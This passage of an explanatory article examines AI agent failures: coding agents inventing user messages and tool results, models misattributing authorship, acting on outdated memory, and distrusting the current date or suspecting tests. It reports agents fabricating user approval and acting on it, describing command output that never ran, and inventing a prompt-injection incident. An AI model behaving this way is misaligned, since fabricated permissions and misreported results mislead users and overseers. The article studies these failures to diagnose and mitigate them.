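Coding agents seem to write the user's replies or the tools' results only rarely. Anthropic's automated monitoring found harmless but erratic behavior, including this error, in less than 0.001% of Fable 5.1's outputs. At that rate, an agent that produces 1,000 outputs while monitoring a training run would have less than a 1% chance of making the error. But that assumes the error is equally likely at any time, and some users think it is more common late in long conversations.

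An agent may also fail to acknowledge that it invented a message. A commenter on Young's post had been working with Opus 4.6, which asked whether to commit its changes and update the project's instruction file. After a notice that a background experiment had finished, a message appeared that approved both steps and chose a new default setting, and the agent began reading a file. The commenter interrupted to write "I didn't type that". The agent replied that the message had appeared to come from the user and that it would disregard it.

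This agent was right and Dwyer's was wrong, but it may not have been better at telling who had written what. The commenter stated that the message was someone else's, while Dwyer only asked a question. Each agent may simply have given the reply that best fitted what its user had just written.

### One model for both sides

A language model trained on conversations can predict the user's side as well as the assistant's. Anthropic uses this in its safety tests, where an investigating model can have the model being tested write turns in roles other than the assistant's. In normal use, role tags and a stop at the end of each turn limit the model to writing the assistant's turns.

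When the model finishes its answer, it should produce a special token that ends the turn. Software recognises the token and stops asking for more text. But the model has to predict that token like any other, so there is some chance it produces a different one.

In the flight search, the model had just asked whether to run the search again, and in most conversations the user's answer comes next. If the model produces the end-of-turn token, the software waits for Dwyer to reply. Otherwise, the most likely continuation is something a user would say, such as "That's enough, thanks!" Those words go into the context, and the model continues as it would after any instruction to stop.

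An agent that works alone has more opportunities to make this mistake, because it takes many turns without anyone reading them. In the commenter's case, timing may also have mattered. The agent had asked the user a question, but the notice about the experiment apparently caused the harness to call the model before the user replied. The model then wrote the user's reply itself.

The invented message is inside the assistant's turn, so its role tag marks it as the assistant's text. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, even when the role tag conflicts with this. An invented message that sounds like Dwyer could therefore have the same effect as one Dwyer wrote. This is a form of self-delusion, since the model's guess about what the user would say becomes evidence of what the user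 said.

One commenter on Young's post worried that a model inclined to skip a failing test, but trained to obey the user, could resolve the conflict by inventing the user's permission. Many of the invented messages do fit this explanation. They approve publication, end an unfinished search or praise the agent's work. But users usually say yes when an assistant asks whether to save its progress, so a model that only predicts the most likely reply would write the same thing. Questions that users normally answer with no would be more informative, because predicting the usual reply would not explain invented permission there.

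### Did the harness mislabel the message?

Dwyer first blamed the harness. On this explanation, the model's internal reasoning somehow receives the user's role tag, so the model is reading its context correctly when it insists that the user wrote the message. The other explanation is that the model writes the user's reply within its own turn and then misjudges who wrote it. The two make different predictions:

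| What to check | If the harness mislabels text | If the model writes the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model's raw output | Ordinary reasoning or an ordinary answer | A reply in the user's voice |
| Role tag in the next request | User | Assistant |
| Same model in a different harness | The error disappears | The error still occurs |
| Different model in the same harness | The error still occurs | The error may become rarer or more common |

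Dwyer saw several cases in one day and then none for months. A faulty update to the harness could produce this pattern, but so could chance.

The wording of the messages is harder to explain as mislabeled reasoning, because a model thinking about what to do next has little reason to thank itself or promise to look at a flight website. But some coding tools ask a model to suggest the user's next message. If the harness stored such a suggestion as though the user had sent it, the result could look just like Dwyer's cases.

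That wouldn't easily explain the messages Young saw. A harness marks the user's turns with role tags, so it doesn't need to add the word "Human:", but a model writing out a conversation might well add it. The commenter's transcript also suggests that the model wrote the invented approval. Claude Code put the same symbol before the approval as before the agent's other messages, and a different symbol before what the commenter really typed. The harness therefore seems to have displayed the message as the agent's, but the agent still treated it as the user's.

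Dwyer became less sure that the harness caused the errors after readers reported similar ones in other products, including ChatGPT's website. Some had noticed that the errors tend to occur when the context window is almost full. This fits the finding that models use their context less reliably as it grows. But a harness also starts to compact the history around then, so a labeling mistake in the summary would show up at the same point in a session.

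The best evidence would be the raw output from the call in which the message first appeared, together with the next request. Screenshots aren't enough, because a harness can display a message one way and tag it another. If the model wrote the message, someone could send it the same context many times without the harness and count how often it writes the user's reply. Repeating the test with a shorter context would show whether length matters.

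Both explanations could be partly right. If the model writes "Human:" followed by an instruction, and the harness parses this as the start of a real user turn, the model has invented the message and the harness has mislabeled it.

The permanent fix depends on the cause, since Anthropic can fix a harness with an update but would probably have to retrain a model. In either case, a harness can protect the user by requiring a key press to approve certain commands, because a "yes" invented by the model doesn't count as a key press. Dwyer had switched these checks off and given the agent access to servers, and many readers replied that this was the real mistake. Dwyer disagreed, arguing that people who use an agent for months learn what kinds of mistakes it makes and decide how much to trust it, and that an agent that invents the user's instructions undermines that judgment.

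### How a model marks its own messages

Once an invented message is in the context, the agent has to work out who wrote it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues at the University of Sydney tested how well models do this. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and gave each one to a model as an assistant message, a user message and a system message, changing only the role tag and its formatting. The models hadn't written any of the texts, so "its own message" here means one that the context attributes to the model.

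Li and colleagues first looked at the vectors inside each model. They measured the distances between the three versions of a text, where *D<sub>US</sub>* is the distance between the user and system versions, and *D<sub>AU</sub>* and *D<sub>AS</sub>* are the distances from the assistant version to those two. They then calculated

> *R<sub>A</sub>* = *D<sub>US</sub>* / ((*D<sub>AU</sub>* + *D<sub>AS</sub>*) / 2)

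A low ratio means that the model sets its own messages apart and treats the other two roles as similar. After the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B, the ratio was 0.26, so the assistant version was almost four times as far from the other two versions as they were from each other. Of the 25 open models, 13 consistently set their own messages apart in the later layers. The researchers call this internal mark a *self-index*.

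Each model was then asked whether the AI, the user or the system had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you (the AI)" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. But only seven of the 25 models recognised their own messages, even under a lenient test that required a model to claim its own messages at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than it claimed others.

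All seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance of this would be

> (13 choose 7) / (25 choose 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

Eight of the models without a mark could reason before answering, but they still attributed at most 8% of their own messages to themselves.

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models that had passed. In each layer, they found the eight directions in which a model's own messages differed most from the same texts presented as user messages. They then replaced the values along those directions with the values from the user version. After this edit, the models claimed their own messages at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made all six models more likely to claim a user's message, some only slightly. The edits didn't affect simple multiplication or the ability to report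 the last number in the message, so they hadn't damaged the models in general.

The edits also changed how some models acted. In a guessing game, one player chooses a secret number and the other guesses it. A message announced that its writer was choosing the number, so the model had to wait for a guess if it had written the message and guess if it hadn't. Editing the mark could make a model switch roles, even though nobody had asked it who wrote anything.

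This resembles the typo case. Dwyer's agent didn't have to state who wrote "Please deploy" before acting on it, but publishing the draft would be right only if Dwyer had written the message.

A model's ability to recognize its own messages can depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's software normally adds an empty reasoning section to an earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left out that section and had the model answer without thinking, its probability of claiming its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. A harness that formats old messages slightly differently could make a model lose track of which ones are its own, even if every role tag is correct.

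The experiment can't fully explain the Claude Code cases. The researchers didn't test Claude because they needed access to the models' internal workings. They also removed every stylistic clue, whereas an invented user message sounds like one speaker but carries another's tag. Earlier work by G. and Lindsey covers the opposite situation, in which models recognised their own text without help from a tag.

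Li and colleagues suspect that models develop the mark during agent training, because an agent does better if it can tell its own records from everything else. Qwen3.8-27B has the mark, but two older models with the same architecture don't, so the architecture alone can't produce it. The researchers haven't yet compared a model before and after agent training.

A model with a stronger sense of authorship might judge its own work too kindly. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade examples of bad behavior and told it either that a Claude model had produced them or that another company's model had. It was more lenient toward Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10.

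### Results from commands that never ran

Agents can also invent what a tool returned. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects several bug reports of this. Its author sells a handbook on false claims by agents, which is a reason for some caution, but the reports describe a specific trigger.

Claude Code can run several commands at once. If one fails, the harness may cancel the others and return blank results or cancellation notices for them. Opus 4.8 then sometimes described the expected output, such as a passed test or a saved file. In one report, it also made up an instruction from the user. In another, it started describing results before the commands had finished.

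A blank result is easy to misread because commands that work, like the file rename in the earlier example, often print nothing. A model that treats every blank as success will be right much of the time. This doesn't excuse Opus 4.8's errors when the harness had reported that a command was canceled, or when the model invented output instead of just assuming success. But the harness could be improved by always stating whether a command ran, even when there is no output.

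The two main reports had 15 and 11 reactions from other users in early June 2026, too few to estimate how often the error occurs. Some users found that it stopped or became much rarer when they went back to Opus 4.7, which suggests a fault in the model. But if Opus 4.8 runs more commands at once than Opus 4.7, it would also trigger more cancellations, and a weakness that both models share would show up more often.

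The guide recommends running unreliable commands separately and checking important results with a new command. For example, a user who doubts that the agent saved a file should have the agent read the file again, because asking "did you save it?" may produce another invented answer. Software can also compare the agent's claims with the harness's log, which is complete because the harness runs every command.

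*When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, by therealjhuber, describes a case in which Claude invented a security incident. Claude reported finding a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a file or web page to make an agent follow their instructions. It said it hadn't run the planted command and asked how to proceed. The user chose to investigate, then wondered whether the injection was real. Claude searched the two files where it might have been and found no trace of it.

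The search is better evidence than Claude's confession, because the user had asked whether Claude had hallucinated the incident, and a model that tends to agree might have said yes even if the incident were real. The invented incident was also unusual because it made the agent look careful, so someone who checks only an agent's claims of success would have missed it.

### Anthropic's tests for invented input

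Anthropic uses the term *input hallucination* for a model that invents or misrepresents what it received. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and abilities, includes a test for this. A summary of that card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, describes two sets of 500 prompts. The first set contains requests for tasks that need a tool the model doesn't have, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. The second contains prompts that refer to missing material, such as an attachment that isn't there.

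Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the 500 prompts about missing tools and 93.8% of those about missing material. Opus 4.5 avoided it in only 35.1% of the missing-tool prompts, and Opus 4.6 in 26.0%. The older models often wrote out a complete tool call and its result, as if a command had run. Mythos Preview instead explained that it didn't have the tool and offered another way to help.

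Opus 4.7 did about as well as Mythos Preview, with 89.5% on missing tools and 91.8% on missing material. These figures are the share of cases without a hallucination, though *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), which reports them, at one point calls them hallucination rates of around 90%. If Opus 4.7 was tested on the same 500 prompts per set, the two-point difference between the models on missing material could easily be due to chance.

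The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is far too large for that. Yet Young saw both models write messages as if they came from the user, and Opus 4.8, which came after these tests, still invented tool results. A model can learn to report that it has no database without learning what to do when the harness cancels a command it does have. A cancelled command is harder to recognise because the tool exists and has probably worked many times earlier in the session.

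Anthropic has reported less specific results for later models. In June 2026, it described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic scored input hallucination as part of a broad audit rather than with a separate set of prompts. In the audit, one model tests another in about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, and a third reviews the transcripts for invented or misrepresented files, tool outputs and past user messages. Mythos 5.1 invented or misrepresented these significantly less than earlier models.

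These scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often models invent input in everyday work. The reviewer scores every transcript for every kind of behavior, including many transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to invent input. The reviewer was also a Claude model, Mythos 5, and might share some of the blind spots of the models it graded.

Anthropic also checked how often a model's final report on a training run clearly contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that the models had in common, this fell from 0.59% of runs for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, though some models released between them had slightly lower rates than Mythos 5.1.

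Anthropic acknowledges that its audit covers very long sessions less well, and users suspect that invented messages are most common in those sessions. It has since added longer tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores to date on the audit, but the overall result combines many kinds of behavior, so it doesn't show how often the model still invents a user's reply.

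## Agents that act on outdated memory

A note that was true when an agent wrote it can become false when the environment changes. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested how agents handle such notes in a game about crossing a frozen lake. In the clearest case, a model with an outdated map died more than twice as often as the same model with no map, even though it could see the lake's current state.

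### An old map of the ice

The lake is an eight-by-eight grid, and each cell is either safe ice or a hole. The agent starts in one corner and has 50 steps to reach the opposite one. Stepping into a hole ends the game. The agent's memory has one sentence for each of the 64 cells, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice, safe to walk". Every sentence is true at first, but Sun and Zhang then turn some of the ice into holes and some of the holes into ice without updating the memory.

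At each step, the model receives its memory and a text listing of the whole current grid, so the old map contradicts part of the listing but doesn't hide any holes.

Some agents had no map, and some had the old map unedited. Others first checked the old map against the grid, and the harness deleted the entries they judged outdated. The table shows results for lakes where about nine cells had changed, with 250 games for each combination. In the remaining games, the agent ran out of steps.

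| Memory | GPT-4o: died | GPT-4o: reached the goal | Claude Sonnet 4.6: died | Claude Sonnet 4.6: reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 28.0% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 53.6% |
| Old map, unchecked | 74.4% | 14.4% | 49.6% | 40.4% |
| Old map, all entries checked at once | 66.0% | 16.0% | 34.8% | 48.8% |
| Old map, checked ten entries at a time | 31.6% | 32.8% | 31.2% | 49.6% |

Sun and Zhang tested four models on three patterns of change, and the unchecked map led to more deaths than no map in 11 of the 12 combinations. The size of the effect varied a lot. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, died in 12% of games with the unchecked map and in 8% without a map.

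On one lake, GPT-4o took the shortest route to cell (5,4), which its map listed as safe, and fell into a hole on the ninth step. In another game on the same lake, the harness had deleted that entry, and the model went around the hole and reached the goal. With no map, it avoided the holes but wandered, and ran out of time two steps from the goal. Deaths with the unchecked map came after 8.5 steps on average, compared with 12.7 without a map.

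### Why deleting the right entries wasn't enough

GPT-4o was already good at spotting outdated entries when it checked them in small batches. To find out whether a perfect check would do better, Sun and Zhang deleted exactly the entries that were wrong. GPT-4o's success rate changed by no more than two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Deleting a false entry stops it from misleading the model but doesn't make the model better at crossing a lake. Even without a map, GPT-4o died in 28% of games on a grid it could see in full. The batch check reduced deaths to about that level. A better check could hardly have reduced them much further, because the remaining entries only repeated what the grid already showed. Sun and Zhang conclude that the remaining problem is choosing the right action.

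Having no memory also worked better in this experiment than it would in most real work, because the agents saw everything at every step and didn't need a map. A coding agent sees only a few files at a time, so it needs notes about the rest, and it can't check every note against the current state of the project before each action.

How the agent checks its memory also matters. When GPT-4o checked all 64 entries at once, it still died in 66% of games, more than twice the rate with batches of ten. Some models could barely detect outdated entries when the grid was given as a picture instead of text. Detection was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of outdated entries a model finds with the share of entries it flags that really are outdated. With pictures, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887, almost the same as with text, while GLM-5.1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.067.

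In one case, GLM-5.1 wrote that the image "clearly shows" light blue ice in a cell that was a dark hole. It marked "safe" entries as outdated about equally often whether the cell was still ice (5.0%) or had become a hole (4.5%). Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that the model followed its memory and ignored the picture. A model that never received a usable picture would produce the same numbers, though. Qwen's score shows that the pictures were readable but not that GLM-5.1 could read them. (Other models reject evidence that they have clearly read, such as the current date.)

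### When the new fact is in the conversation

A long conversation mixes old and new facts, whereas the harness on the lake kept the old map separate from the current grid. Suppose a user plans a party for 40 guests, and an agent works out that they need five tables of eight. Later the guest list grows to 56. If the agent still orders five tables, it has acted on the old plan, even if it can correctly say how many guests are coming.

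*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines *state drift* as an agent acting on a stale or incomplete version of a fact even though the fact is present in its context.

One study measured drift using questions about past conversations from the LongMemEval benchmark, in a version where the prompt includes every conversation the answer depends on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two language models acting as judges both classed 16 of these failures as drift, which is 44.4% of the failures and about 5% of all the questions.

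Fan and colleagues also examined failures from MemoryArena, a set of longer tasks for agents:

| Task | Share of failures classed as drift |
|---|---|
| Shopping | 63.5% |
| Search | 38.5% |
| Travel planning | 19.0% |

These rates depend a good deal on the judge. For the 36 LongMemEval failures, DeepSeek-V4 alone found drift in 63.9% and GPT-4o in 55.6%. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.67 when DeepSeek-V4 judged the same failures twice, but only 0.37 between DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o. Two people then labeled 12 failures, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed. One person found drift in one failure and the other in three, while the judge had found it in six. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits.

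Failures labeled "drift" seem to include both reliance on outdated information and overlooked facts. In one conversation, a user mentions a 1-gallon fish tank in passing and later talks at length about a 20-gallon tank. The user also has a 5-gallon tank. Asked how many tanks the user has, the model answers two instead of three. Both judges called this drift, but the model had overlooked a fact rather than relied on an outdated one.

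The judges found drift in 10 of 14 failures on questions that combine several conversations, but in only 2 of 8 failures on questions about a fact that had changed. The samples are small, but much of this drift may come from combining facts badly rather than relying on outdated ones.

### Writing out what replaced what

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark, StateMemBench, to separate these problems. It contains 234 artificial conversations with 322 questions, and each question has a known wrong answer that results from a mistake such as using a replaced value or failing to recalculate a total. Some questions test the opposite mistake, discarding an original value that is still correct.

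The questions were designed to mislead a careless reader, and having the whole conversation in its context did little to help DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It answered 14.9% of them correctly and gave the predicted wrong answer to 64.0%.

A much more effective remedy has the model list each relevant item's successive values, and the turn in which each appeared, before answering. The model then applies a few rules, such as replacing earlier values with later ones and recalculating any figure derived from others. On a sample of 60 questions, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 28.3% to 71.7% with Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts for agents. In a control test, the model had the same material and wrote equally long notes without a set structure, and it scored 56.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from rereading the conversation and taking notes, and about 15 points came from the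 structure.

The same people wrote the rules and the traps, so the remedy may work better on this benchmark than elsewhere. On LongMemEval, the structure made little difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though it helped a smaller Qwen model. Letting the model think first didn't clearly help either. On 50 LongMemEval questions, accuracy was 84% without thinking and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

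### Lessons about the wrong object

Besides outdated facts from the world or a user, an agent can save false conclusions of its own, as Gemini did about its goals in Pokémon Blue. This is a particular risk with Reflexion, a method in which agents write down lessons after a failure and read them before trying again.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied old logs of Reflexion agents in the household game ALFWorld. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had up to 15 attempts at each task, which the game restated at the start of every attempt. On 16 of the 50 tasks that an agent had failed at least once, at least half of the later lessons the agent wrote were near copies of earlier ones.

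None of the 121 lessons for those 16 tasks named the object that its task was about. For example, one agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its lessons were about a tomato and a microwave.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that the agents invented explanations because they could learn from the game only that they had failed, not why. To supply some facts, the researchers wrote a program that searched the log for commands that had no effect and those the agent had kept repeating, then added these to the prompt for the next lesson. With this addition, 134 of 156 lessons (86%) named the right object, but the agents solved only 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts.

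The extracted failures may not be the only reason for the 86%. The new prompt also repeated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, which could have been enough to make the lessons mention the mug again. No test separated the effect of the extracted failures from that of these other changes.

The gap between 86% and 3 of 16 shows that remembering the task and being able to do it are separate problems. Without any lessons, the agents solved two of the tasks, both on the first attempt. Those two had taken seven and eight attempts with the original lessons, so false memories did hold the agents back there. Most of the other tasks failed for some other reason. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its lessons but also solved only two tasks. When it also received the extracted failures, it spent 47 steps of one task on commands the game didn't accept,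 such as "check shelf 1 for book" instead of "go to shelf 1".

The figure of 0 in 121 may be unreliable. Dixit and colleagues count none of the 16 tasks as solved by the original method, but also report that these tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve. It would be strange for agents to finish so many tasks while writing only about other objects. A mismatch between the numbering of the old logs and the task files would also produce a count of zero. The comparison between the newer runs doesn't have this problem and is better evidence that correct lessons are not enough.

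Written lessons can also help agents. *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?* describes agents that searched for new materials in a series of rounds. Two Qwen models found on average 4.6 and 6.5 more new stable materials per round when they wrote lessons between rounds.

### What a belief state adds

A saved map or lesson is stored as a fact, so it can't become less certain with age. A belief state can represent growing uncertainty because it gives a probability for each way the world might be. Suppose an agent is looking for a laptop that could be in any of four places, one of which is the bed. If the laptop is on the bed, a quick glance misses it 20% of the time, perhaps because of the blankets. If it is in one of the other places, looking there always finds it.

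| What happens | Dresser | Bed | Drawer | Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search begins | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The agent looks in the dresser and finds nothing | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| It glances at the bed and sees nothing | 0% | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| It looks at the shelf and finds the laptop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| An hour passes, with a 10% chance that someone moves the laptop | 3% | 3% | 3% | 90% |

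The laptop's location is the hidden state, and each row is a belief state. A summary written after the third row might describe the laptop as not on the bed, which leaves out the 9% chance that it is. A summary written after the fourth row would describe the laptop as on the shelf, and would still do so a week later.

The general rule for getting from one row to the next is

> *b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

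Here *b* is the old belief, *a* is the agent's action and *o* is what it then observes. The sum gives how likely each new state *s*′ is, given the ways the world could have changed. The first factor gives more weight to the states that best explain the observation. The symbol ∝ means the agent then scales the results to add up to 1.

On the frozen lake, about 14% of the saved entries were outdated. An agent that maintained a belief state would therefore have started with about 86% confidence in each entry, and one look at the current grid would have shown it whether the entry was still correct. GPT-4o had all the information it needed to do this but still walked into the hole.

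For most agents, the hidden state is much bigger than a laptop's location. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026) point out in *The Context Gathering Decision Process* that it can be a whole codebase, a company's database or the web. Nobody can list every possible codebase with a probability for each, so designers have to approximate.

### Sentences with degrees of certainty

The first design is Agent-BRACE, the labeled list of claims that Singh and colleagues tried in text-based games. It uses seven labels. When they trained a version with only two, "confirmed" and "unknown", the Qwen3-4B agent's average success rate fell from 79.3% to 65.3%.

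Singh and colleagues also checked the labels' accuracy using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and an agent that always says 50% scores 0.25. Agent-BRACE improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over a game, which is still worse than always saying 50%, although they describe it as better than chance.

The labels may be better than the score suggests, because Singh and colleagues scored "unknown" as a probability of about 0, the same as "false". An honest "unknown" about a true claim therefore counted as a large error. This would distort the score most early in a game, when the agent knows the least.

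If the list is wrong, the agent has little information for correcting it. Neither of its two models receives the history, and the one that updates the list receives only the previous list and the new observation. Once "the drawer is empty" is labeled "confirmed", the agent may have no reason to open the drawer again, and it no longer has the original evidence. A person can at least read the list and find the mistake.

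### Beliefs that a second check can reject

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Progression of States, which does more to catch such mistakes. Its belief lists the relevant objects, their conditions and how they relate, with a source and a confidence level for each entry. It also lists *gaps*, which are things the agent still has to find out or do.

After each action, the model drafts an update to the belief. A checker then looks for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that conflict with what the agent has observed. The model revises the draft before using it.

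A belief can pass this check and still lead nowhere, so the software also watches for an agent that keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. Luo and colleagues call this *belief trapping*. Over the last eight steps, the software calculates a health score:

> *H* = 1 − *P* × max(*S*, *R*)

*P* is the share of gaps that have stayed open throughout, *S* is the share of steps without progress, and *R* measures how often the belief returns to an earlier version. The agent counts as trapped when *H* is 0.25 or less, and the software then gives the model instructions on what to avoid and what kind of progress to look for. For example, if the agent's only gap has stayed open for all eight steps (*P* = 1) and six of those steps brought no progress (*S* = 0.75), *H* is at most 0.25 and the agent counts as trapped.

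In one case, an agent was trying to explain why an online shop's inventory service had slowed down. It couldn't tell whether the service was waiting for a database or busy with its own processing, and searching more logs didn't help. The software prompted it to stop repeating itself and look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more unproductive steps, the agent checked the processor's activity and found the right answer.

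Progression of States needs no training and gave the best results with all three models tested on each of four benchmarks. In ALFWorld, it raised Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate from 62.7% with plain history to 88.8%. Removing the checker lowered the rate to 73.9%, and removing the treatment for trapping lowered it to 73.1%, so both parts contributed. GLM-5.3 had less room to improve and went from 93.3% to 97.0%.

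This checking takes a lot of computation. On a benchmark about diagnosing software failures, Progression of States used about five times as many tokens as an agent working from its plain history, and raised accuracy from 24.3% to 38.8%. Some of this improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the belief itself.

The checker is also the same model as the agent, so it may share the agent's false assumptions, as the critic did in Pokémon Blue. And a false belief can be consistent. If one of the gaps were "find the tea for the guard", the software would probably detect that the agent was making no progress. But the recovery step keeps the same gap as its target, so it might send the agent to look for the tea somewhere else.

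Kausik and colleagues take a blunter approach, which might suit that situation better. Their software ends the search when an agent's queries keep repeating and the results contain little new information, and the agent then has to answer with what it knows. This saved up to 39% of tokens without reducing accuracy. It works for questions because the agent can always give its best answer, but ending the search doesn't help an agent that still has to get past a guard.

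An agent can fail even when its beliefs are accurate. In medical cases, Luo and colleagues found that many wrong diagnoses came after the agent had received the correct information, because the model didn't know enough medicine to interpret it. Similarly, some household agents remembered the mug but still couldn't finish the task.

### Beliefs that no one can read

The third design, in *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), stores the belief as vectors like those inside the model instead of as words. One vector holds what all the possibilities have in common, such as the dresser being empty. Several others, each with a weight, represent different possibilities, such as the laptop being on the bed or in the drawer.

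Before the agent sees the result of an action, the software predicts that result under each possibility. It then compares the predictions with the actual result and updates the vectors and weights. The model receives the belief as 12 extra vectors in front of its input, however long the task has lasted, so it doesn't have to reread its history or write a summary.

With this belief, a Qwen3-8B agent succeeded in 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.5% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science. The same model trained with its full history scored 62.5% and 40.5%. PABU, a rival method that keeps its belief in text, scored 86.5% and 61.5%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.5% in ALFWorld with its full history and no special training, although Ding and colleagues write that their agent beats leading commercial models.

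They also list Agent-BRACE, which stores its beliefs as text with certainty labels, at only 30.5% in ALFWorld. Singh and colleagues had reported almost the same score, 30.7%, for a version trained only on other games. LAMB learned from expert play in ALFWorld itself, so the difference may come more from training than from how each agent stores its beliefs.

| Design | Model | ALFWorld success | Same model with its history | Training |
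|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | Qwen3-4B | 30.7% | 27.9% | On another game |
| Progression of States | Qwen3.7-Plus | 88.8% | 62.7% | None |
| LAMB | Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 62.5% | On ALFWorld |

The three tests also used different sets of tasks and step limits, so each design's improvement over the same model given its history is more informative than its score.

LAMB's training needs labels that give the true state of the world at each step. A simulator can supply these, but an office or a live website can't. After training, the agent relies only on its observations. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the design rules out impossible beliefs. A single possibility could, for example, place the laptop on the bed and in the drawer at once. A checker like the one in Progression of States couldn't catch this, because the belief contains no sentences to compare. If the agent keeps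 going back to an empty drawer, its developer can't find the false entry in the belief and delete it.

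## The wrong date and the assumed test: when a model decides the evidence is fake

The harness could delete the outdated map saved on the frozen lake, but it can't delete what a model learned from training data that has since gone out of date. On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and told it the year was 2025. Gemini 3 insisted it was still 2024. When Karpathy offered proof, the model accused him of tricking it with fake images and search results, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*.

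Gemini 3's training data ran only to 2024, and its search tool was off. Once Karpathy turned the tool on, the model found the year and wrote "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. This was a single conversation, but other users replied with similar stories. Some had tried to convince a model who led their country, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025).

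### Why the present looks unlikely

A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training data ends. The data contains nothing written later, so a model that predicts today's date as it predicts other text will probably give a date before the cutoff. That date may be well before the cutoff, because people keep writing about a month for years afterward, and the data includes little of that later writing for the last months it covers.

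A model that reasoned about its own situation would guess a date later than the end of its training data. Developers need months to turn that data into a finished model, and people then use the model for a year or more. So for a model with data through 2024, 2025 is a better guess than 2024, even without a clock. Gemini 3 probably had the information to work this out, since its training data would have included plenty about how companies release models.

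Models also have reason to suspect that they are in a test. In reinforcement learning, they do huge numbers of artificial tasks with invented companies, emails and files, and safety testers then give them more such tasks. If someone asks an agent to break into a network, an exercise is often the most likely explanation. In about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

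A model that is wrong about the date can become more suspicious that it is being tested, because a page dated 2026 looks fake if it expects an earlier year. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Mythos 5 whether a certain software developer was a real person. In 12% of its answers, the model cited the date 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had deployed it in June 2026. In about 1%, it also argued that a fake internet would show the same date everywhere. Agreement between independent sources is normally evidence that they are right, so very little could correct a model that reasons this way. These figures come from one unusual scenario and don't measure how often models get the date wrong in ordinary use.

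### How proof becomes suspected forgery

A short calculation with made-up numbers shows how good evidence can look like a forgery. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that it is 2024 and gives 2025 the remaining 0.1%. A user then shows it a screenshot of a news page from November 2025. Say that half of users would do this if it really were 2025, and that 1% would forge such a screenshot in 2024. The screenshot is then 50 times as likely if the year is 2025, which makes it strong evidence. By Bayes' rule,

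> P(2025 | screenshot) = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048

The model should still be about 95% sure that it is 2024 and that the screenshot is therefore forged. A second screenshot would hardly change this, because a user who forged one would probably forge another.

The user can't easily forge the results of the model's own search. Suppose such a search is certain to return pages from 2025 if that is the year, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in 2024:

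| Starting belief that it is 2025 | After the screenshot | After the model's own search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 98% | More than 99.99% |

On these numbers, the accusation of forgery follows correctly from a mistaken starting belief. A model that had allowed for the time since its training cutoff would have accepted the first screenshot.

A harness can avoid most of this by putting the date in the context or providing a search tool. But a model that treats its whole environment as possibly artificial can also discount the date and the search results.

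### A test with a real target

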